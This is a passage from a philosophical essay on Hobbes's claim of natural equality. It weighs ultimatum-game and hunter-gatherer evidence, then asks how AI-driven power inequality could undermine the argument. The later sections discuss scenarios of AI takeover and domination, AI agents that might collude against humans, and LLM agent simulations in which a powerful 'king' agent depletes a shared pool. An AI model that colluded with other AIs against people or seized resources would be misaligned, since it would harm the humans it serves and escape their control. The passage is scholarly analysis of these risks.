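People who think well of themselves may still accept a bad deal. Economists have used the ultimatum game to study when people refuse one. One player, the proposer, receives a sum, say $10, and offers some of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If he refuses, both get nothing. The players are anonymous to each other and play only once, so a responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar.

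Most responders do not behave like that. Gintis and colleagues report that researchers have run the game in more than 30 countries, sometimes for substantial sums. The most common offer is usually half the money, and responders often reject offers of less than a quarter. People who reject a low offer often say afterwards that they were angry at the proposer's greed and wanted to punish it. They resemble the people Hobbes describes, who would rather fight than accept less than their due.

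Many of the players in those experiments were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, therefore took the game to 15 small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the money. In every society, people behaved as if they cared about more than their own gain, but they did not all refuse unequal shares. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, almost three-quarters of the offers were a quarter of the money or less, and responders refused only one.

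Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders refused these generous offers about as often as they refused low ones. Gintis and colleagues connect this with competitive gift-giving, in which a large gift raises the giver's status and lowers that of the person who accepts it. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes likewise says that people secretly hate someone they consider their equal if he does them favours too great to repay. The Au and Gnau responders seem to have refused generous offers because accepting them would have lowered their standing.

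Henrich and colleagues found that differences in how societies live explain much of the variation in how much people share. People tended to share more where they were more involved in markets and gained more from everyday cooperation. This is awkward for Hobbes, who makes claims about how people behave by nature. If people refuse low offers partly out of a habit learned from trading with strangers, he cannot assume they would do so in a state of nature without trade.

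The game also differs from Hobbes's situation because its rules give every responder the power that Hobbes tries to find in the human body. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 loses $2 and costs the proposer $8, so even the weakest responder can hurt the proposer more than he hurts himself. Refusing peace also risks far more than refusing $2. In the earlier example with odds of 9 to 1, Gamma gave in because resistance would probably have killed him. The experiments show that many people will give up a little money to reject unequal terms, but not that they will risk their lives to do so.

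Hawkes's account of the Hadza shows people rejecting unequal shares outside a laboratory. When a hunter kills a large animal, men, women and children converge on the carcass and ask for their share, sometimes with a hint of threat. The hunter's household generally keeps 10 per cent or less of the meat, and nobody acts as if he had a right to exclude the others. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, who also studies the Hadza, told Baylor University in *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* that equality results when everyone demands a share from whoever has plenty. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (2025), he and Chris von Rueden attribute such relative equality to self-interest, including concern for status and independence.

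This is close to the postulate reading, because people can keep one another equal without believing that they are equally able. Some of their methods would have troubled Hobbes, though. Thomson and colleagues describe groups that mock a hunter and his meat if he is not modest about the kill. The mockery enforces something like Hobbes's ninth law of nature, against pride, but it breaks his eighth law, against showing contempt.

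However, a great many people have lived in low positions without rebelling. According to Gintis and colleagues, the egalitarian system lasted until people could accumulate wealth, after which authoritarian leaders could again dominate the rest. Boehm likewise exempts powerful chiefdoms, kingdoms and early states from his account of followers who control their leaders. Hierarchies like these would be hard to explain if everyone refused unequal terms.

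Hobbes could answer that their subjects obeyed out of fear, or because they had consented to a ruler, without agreeing that they were inferior by nature. That may be true of many of them, but he would then be conceding that people who cannot win will accept peace on very unequal terms. The premise that people refuse such terms would hold only where they have enough power to make refusal worthwhile.

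### The best-supported claim

The best supported of the four claims is that people think themselves at least equal to others. A large body of evidence from many samples supports it, although that evidence concerns people's peers, not their superiors. The claim of common vulnerability is the next best supported. It is probably true of small groups with lethal weapons, but the evidence is mostly descriptive, with few counts of who could or did kill whom. People do refuse unequal terms, but this varies a good deal between societies and depends on what they lose by refusing. The claim that equal time gives equal prudence has the weakest support.

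This supports the postulate reading more than the factual reading that relies on equal abilities, because the postulate reading depends on people thinking highly of themselves, whether or not they deserve it. The postulate reading also requires people to act on that opinion when they negotiate, which they do most reliably when refusal hurts the other side. A weaker factual reading, which claims only that nobody in the state of nature is safe, is compatible with the evidence on muscle and practice. The postulate reading depends on that claim too.

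## What inequality of power created by AI would do to the argument

Hobbes thought no human being was strong enough to be sure of surviving for long in a state of war. Both readings of natural equality depend on this claim, and nobody has yet been strong enough to disprove it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change that if it gave one person, government or machine a power that everyone else together could not resist.

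Few writers have discussed AI in terms of Hobbes's equality. Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, sets out a version of the postulate reading and devotes the paper's last two sections to the changes that general AI might bring. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, treats equality as a fact. A programmer can run many agents from the same code, so they can have exactly the same abilities, which is more than Hobbes could claim for people. Long also takes the ninth law to depend on real equality, since the strong would otherwise find it in their interest to dominate the weak.

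In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, Dienstag reaches a view close to the postulate reading, though he does not mention Hobbes. He calls human equality "an incomplete political achievement" rather than a biological fact, and thinks it can survive new technology if people keep committing themselves to it. Whether Hobbes could agree depends on his premises, especially his account of why the strong need the weak.

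### How a ruler could stop needing people

Even a tyrant has needed other people so far. In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war, Hobbes says that the power of the mighty rests only on "the opinion and belief of the people". He grants that an army can make subjects obey, but asks, "what shall force the army?" Soldiers may refuse to fire, officials may ignore orders, and workers may stop producing the goods the ruler taxes. None of these people could beat the ruler and his army in a fight, but he still has to keep enough of them on his side.

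Automation could free a ruler from dependence on soldiers, clerks and workers. Armed machines would fire on whomever their controller chose. Software could assess taxes, issue permits and pass on orders without clerks who might delay or leak them. If machines also grew the food and built the weapons, a general strike would do him little harm. As of October 2026, armies, police forces and tax offices still need human staff, so no ruler has become this independent.

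AI could block both of the ways Hobbes says the weakest man can kill the strongest, by secret plot and by alliance with others. Plotters need secrecy and a way to get near the victim. Software that reads messages and tracks faces across cameras could expose them, and a ruler with automated guards and an automated kitchen would have fewer servants to fear. Allies need to find and trust one another, which is hard if the first person to suggest resistance expects to be arrested before he gets an answer. Numbers would also matter less if the ruler could build machines faster than the rebels could recruit.

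But AI could also make strong people less safe. An engineer who maintains a ruler's AI guards might turn them on him, just as a cook might poison him. The ruler could replace his engineers with AI, but he would then have to trust that AI. A rival might also steal the software. And AI might help a weak person make a weapon that he could never have made alone. That would make Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest closer to the truth than it was in 1651. AI therefore defeats the claim only if it protects the strong more than it helps the weak attack them.

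If the AI itself were the strong party, it might have no single body to attack and no need to sleep. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that the best protection against an already malicious AI would be a "Leviathan" of many AI agents, which would delegate their power in exchange for protection and order. It compares this to human groups banding together against a would-be despot, and warns that the agents might collude against humans. Alliances would still restrain the strongest, but the allies would be machines, and people would be safe only if the machines had some reason to protect them.

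### Which kinds of equality AI could defeat

The four kinds of equality would fail under different conditions:

| Kind of equality | What AI would have to do to defeat it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of faculties | Give some people or machines far greater abilities of their own | Everyone might still be vulnerable |
| Common vulnerability | Make someone safe from every plot and alliance | Everyone else would still be vulnerable |
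| Equality of right | Unequal power alone would not defeat it | A liberty to resist, with little hope of success |
| Acknowledged equality | Remove the strong party's reason to grant it, or the weak party's will to demand it | Equality among those who still need peace with one another |

Equality of faculties could survive great inequality of power created by AI, because Hobbes's claim is about what people have by nature. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he distinguishes natural power from instrumental power, such as riches and friends. A man who owns a million armed machines has more instrumental power, but his own body and mind are no better than before. He and his victims could still be roughly equal in their faculties, but that equality would not protect them from his machines.

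In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard describes a change that would affect the faculties themselves. He argues that human beings now have roughly the same intelligence, since speakers of one language can learn another. If people could buy larger brains, and greater intelligence made them richer, the gap in intelligence would keep growing. The most intelligent would eventually speak languages that the rest could never learn, and most people would lose their part in social decisions.

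Such a gap could also prevent the kind of covenant Hobbes describes. He says in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that people cannot make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept a transfer of right. People who could not follow the terms of an agreement would be in a similar position to those animals. But the more intelligent party could explain the terms more simply, if it had any reason to want an agreement.

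Equality of right is the hardest kind of equality for AI to undermine, because buying a powerful machine does not make other people the buyer's subjects. But this equality would not protect anyone from the machine's owner. If his power were irresistible, he would not have fear as a reason to give up his own right to rule.

Acknowledged equality could fail because the strong no longer need peace with the weak, or because the weak stop thinking themselves equal and accept a lower place. The weak seem less likely to accept a lower place if a person owns the machines. People who lose their jobs to AI may admit that it does the work better without admitting that its owner is a better man. They might keep refusing unequal terms long after their refusal has stopped hurting the owner.

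### Whether the strong would still gain from the weak

Economists have built models of what a very powerful AI would take from people if no government could restrain it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) adapts Piccione and Rubinstein's "jungle economy", a model in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. If an AI is stronger than each human being and always gains from having more, it takes all the resources in the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no one can do better by changing only his own behaviour.

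In the model, the AI does not have to be stronger than all human beings together, because they cannot form coalitions and an attacker loses nothing by using force. Hobbes would reject both assumptions about people, since his weak men join forces and his conqueror risks his life in every fight. The model therefore describes what would follow if AI had already made alliances useless and reduced an attacker's losses to little or nothing. Even then, an AI that wanted only a limited amount would leave the rest.

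*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful, although it also assumes an AI that is stronger than human beings, wants what they have and does not share their aims. It describes three limits on what such an AI would take:

- If people can move between rival AIs, one that takes too much drives them away and loses future income.
- If people cannot leave, a patient AI still takes only part of what they make, because it will gain from what they produce later.
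- People can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which makes robbing them unprofitable.

These are good reasons for the AI not to ruin people, but weaker reasons to treat them as equals. A patient robber might take 40 per cent of everyone's income forever without acknowledging his victims as equals. If the worst they could do to him was work less, he would have peace on unequal terms, which Hobbes assumes is impossible in his argument for the ninth law.

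The three limits also depend on human work being worth something to the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) questions whether it would be. A predator needs its prey to survive, but AI systems are designed to do what people do, so they may be more like an invasive species that displaces another. If machines did all the work more cheaply, people would have no income worth protecting and could not threaten to stop working. The paper concludes that people cannot count on a bargain with a much stronger AI, because strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker side.

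This disagreement matters to Hobbes's argument because he concentrates on what the weak can do to the strong by force. People who could never kill their ruler might still get decent terms if he needed their labour. AI would have to take away that bargaining power, as well as their ability to fight, to leave them powerless.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested how language models behave when one agent in a group has more power than the others. Four agents running on the same model drew money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. In one version all four had the same powers. In another, one was a "king" who saw what the others had taken and could then take everything that remained.

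The king usually destroyed the pool. Borah ran each version five times per model and gives detailed results for six models. Five of the six kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run when the agents were equal, but only GPT-4o did so with a king. In the successful runs that Borah illustrates, the king took little at first and a large share in the final round. This fits the idea that a strong party restrains itself while it has future income to protect, and suggests that the restraint might end when it no longer does. But the other agents could not punish the king or combine against him, so the experiment excludes the main way Hobbes's weak people defend themselves.

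Simulations modelled directly on Hobbes do not test his premise about power either, because their designers build rough equality into them. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated nine GPT-3.5 agents that could farm, trade and rob one another. In the baseline runs, all the agents eventually submitted to one of them. Over 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 per cent of actions before submission to 4 per cent afterwards. But the designers drew the agents' strength from a narrow range, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, to prevent one agent from dominating too early. By their formula, an agent two standard deviations above the mean beats one two standard deviations below it only about 69 times in 100, and odds of 9 to 1 would require a gap of about 11 standard deviations. They also tried other spreads of strength, but no agent could kill another, and the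 rules made submission permanent. Long gave every agent the same moves and rewards, with 10 points for invading a neighbour's land and a loss of 25 for being invaded. These simulations can show how near-equals come to obey a sovereign, but not what happens when someone has irresistible power from the start.

### When it pays to grant equality

A simple calculation shows when a strong party has a selfish reason to grant equality. Suppose that equal terms would cost him *c*, counting whatever wealth, power and rank he would have to give up. If he refuses them, the weak resist, and with probability *q* they do him damage *L*. His expected loss from refusing is *q* × *L*, so granting equality pays only if

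*qL* > *c*

With *c* = 10 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 per cent, so he should grant equality if the weak have more than a 1 per cent chance of doing the damage.

Under *moderate* inequality, the weak might have a 20 per cent chance. The strong party would then lose 200 on average by refusing equality, 20 times as much as he would lose by granting it. So Hobbes's argument works well even if the weak are not nearly as strong as he is.

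If the inequality is overwhelming, their chance might be 0.1 per cent. He would then lose 1 on average by refusing equality and 10 by accepting it, so he does better to refuse. But he would have to be confident that their total chance over his whole reign was this low, because even a small risk soon adds up if it recurs every day.

The most interesting case is *uncertain* inequality. Suppose that a ruler has automated guards. If they work properly, the weak have a 0.1 per cent chance of hurting him, but if the guards have a hidden flaw, the chance is 20 per cent. He is 90 per cent sure that they work. The overall chance is then

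0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

This is above the threshold, so he should grant equality even though his guards probably work. He would have to be more than about 95 per cent sure they work for refusing to be the better choice. That might be hard, since the best test of the guards would be a real rebellion.

But uncertainty does not guarantee peace. The ruler may overestimate his guards and refuse equal terms, and the weak may overestimate their chances and rebel. The weak may also expect the ruler to grow stronger, in which case he could grant equality while he needs peace and withdraw it once his guards are reliable. That would give them a reason to attack while they still can. Hobbes likewise advises a victor to act against a beaten enemy while he still can.

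People might try to keep *q* above the threshold by dividing control of the machines so that no one person could use them all. Hobbes could hardly recommend this, because he thought that dividing sovereign power led to civil war. But his undivided sovereign has been safe to live under partly because the sovereign's strength depended on his subjects' obedience. With automated forces, he could have all the authority Hobbes gave him without needing their obedience.

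AI could also change the other two quantities. If a ruler had spare factories and did not need human labour, the weak could do him less damage. With *L* = 100, they would need more than a 10 per cent chance of doing that damage to make equality worthwhile for him. But AI might also make him so rich that he could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost. If *c* fell to 0.5 and *L* stayed at 1,000, even a 0.1 per cent chance would be enough.

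Hobbes would probably doubt that *c* could fall so far for a human ruler. He says in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that a man's joy consists in comparing himself with others. A ruler might happily give his subjects food and houses but find it very hard to admit that they were his equals. An AI without pride would not have this difficulty, but it might also have no use for its subjects' recognition.

### Whether the postulate reading is immune

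Hobbes means the ninth law to hold even if nature has made people unequal. No discovery about anyone's abilities therefore seems able to refute it, even if AI made some people far more intelligent than others.

But the argument for the law relies on the weak refusing peace on unequal terms. Their refusal gives the strong a reason to grant equality only if the strong need their agreement. A ruler does not need it if he can keep the peace by force and would lose less by doing so than by accepting equal terms. Hoekstra's condition that natural inequalities must not be overwhelming, widespread and manifest does not rule out a single ruler of this kind.

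The postulate reading can therefore survive large differences in intelligence created by AI, which would refute a claim that people's faculties are equal. But neither it nor a factual reading based on common vulnerability would hold for a party that had nothing to fear and nothing to gain from anyone else. Everyone else would still have Hobbes's reason to acknowledge one another as equals, because they could still hurt one another.

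The ninth law might bind even an irresistible ruler if the laws of nature are commands of God. Hobbes says in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* that the sovereign must answer to God for how he keeps them. A ruler who could defeat every human being would still be weaker than God, and so have a reason to obey. This answer is consistent, but it helps only if the ruler believes it, and it is not the reason Hobbes gives for the ninth law.

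Equality could also be a purely moral postulate. On this view, people owe one another equal standing because each has a life that can go well or badly, or because each can make choices, whether or not they can hurt anyone. This postulate would hold whether inequality of power was moderate, uncertain or overwhelming. It would also allow people to object to even a kind ruler with irresistible power, as republican philosophers do when they say that nobody is free while a master could interfere with him at will.

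Dienstag's political commitment could survive in the same way if the powerful continued to share it. He worries that genetically modified people might try to withdraw from the common conversation. If equality is a moral postulate, they would be wrong to do so. But Hobbes wanted a reason that would move even people who cared only about themselves, and he could not give one to people who were safe without the rest of humanity.
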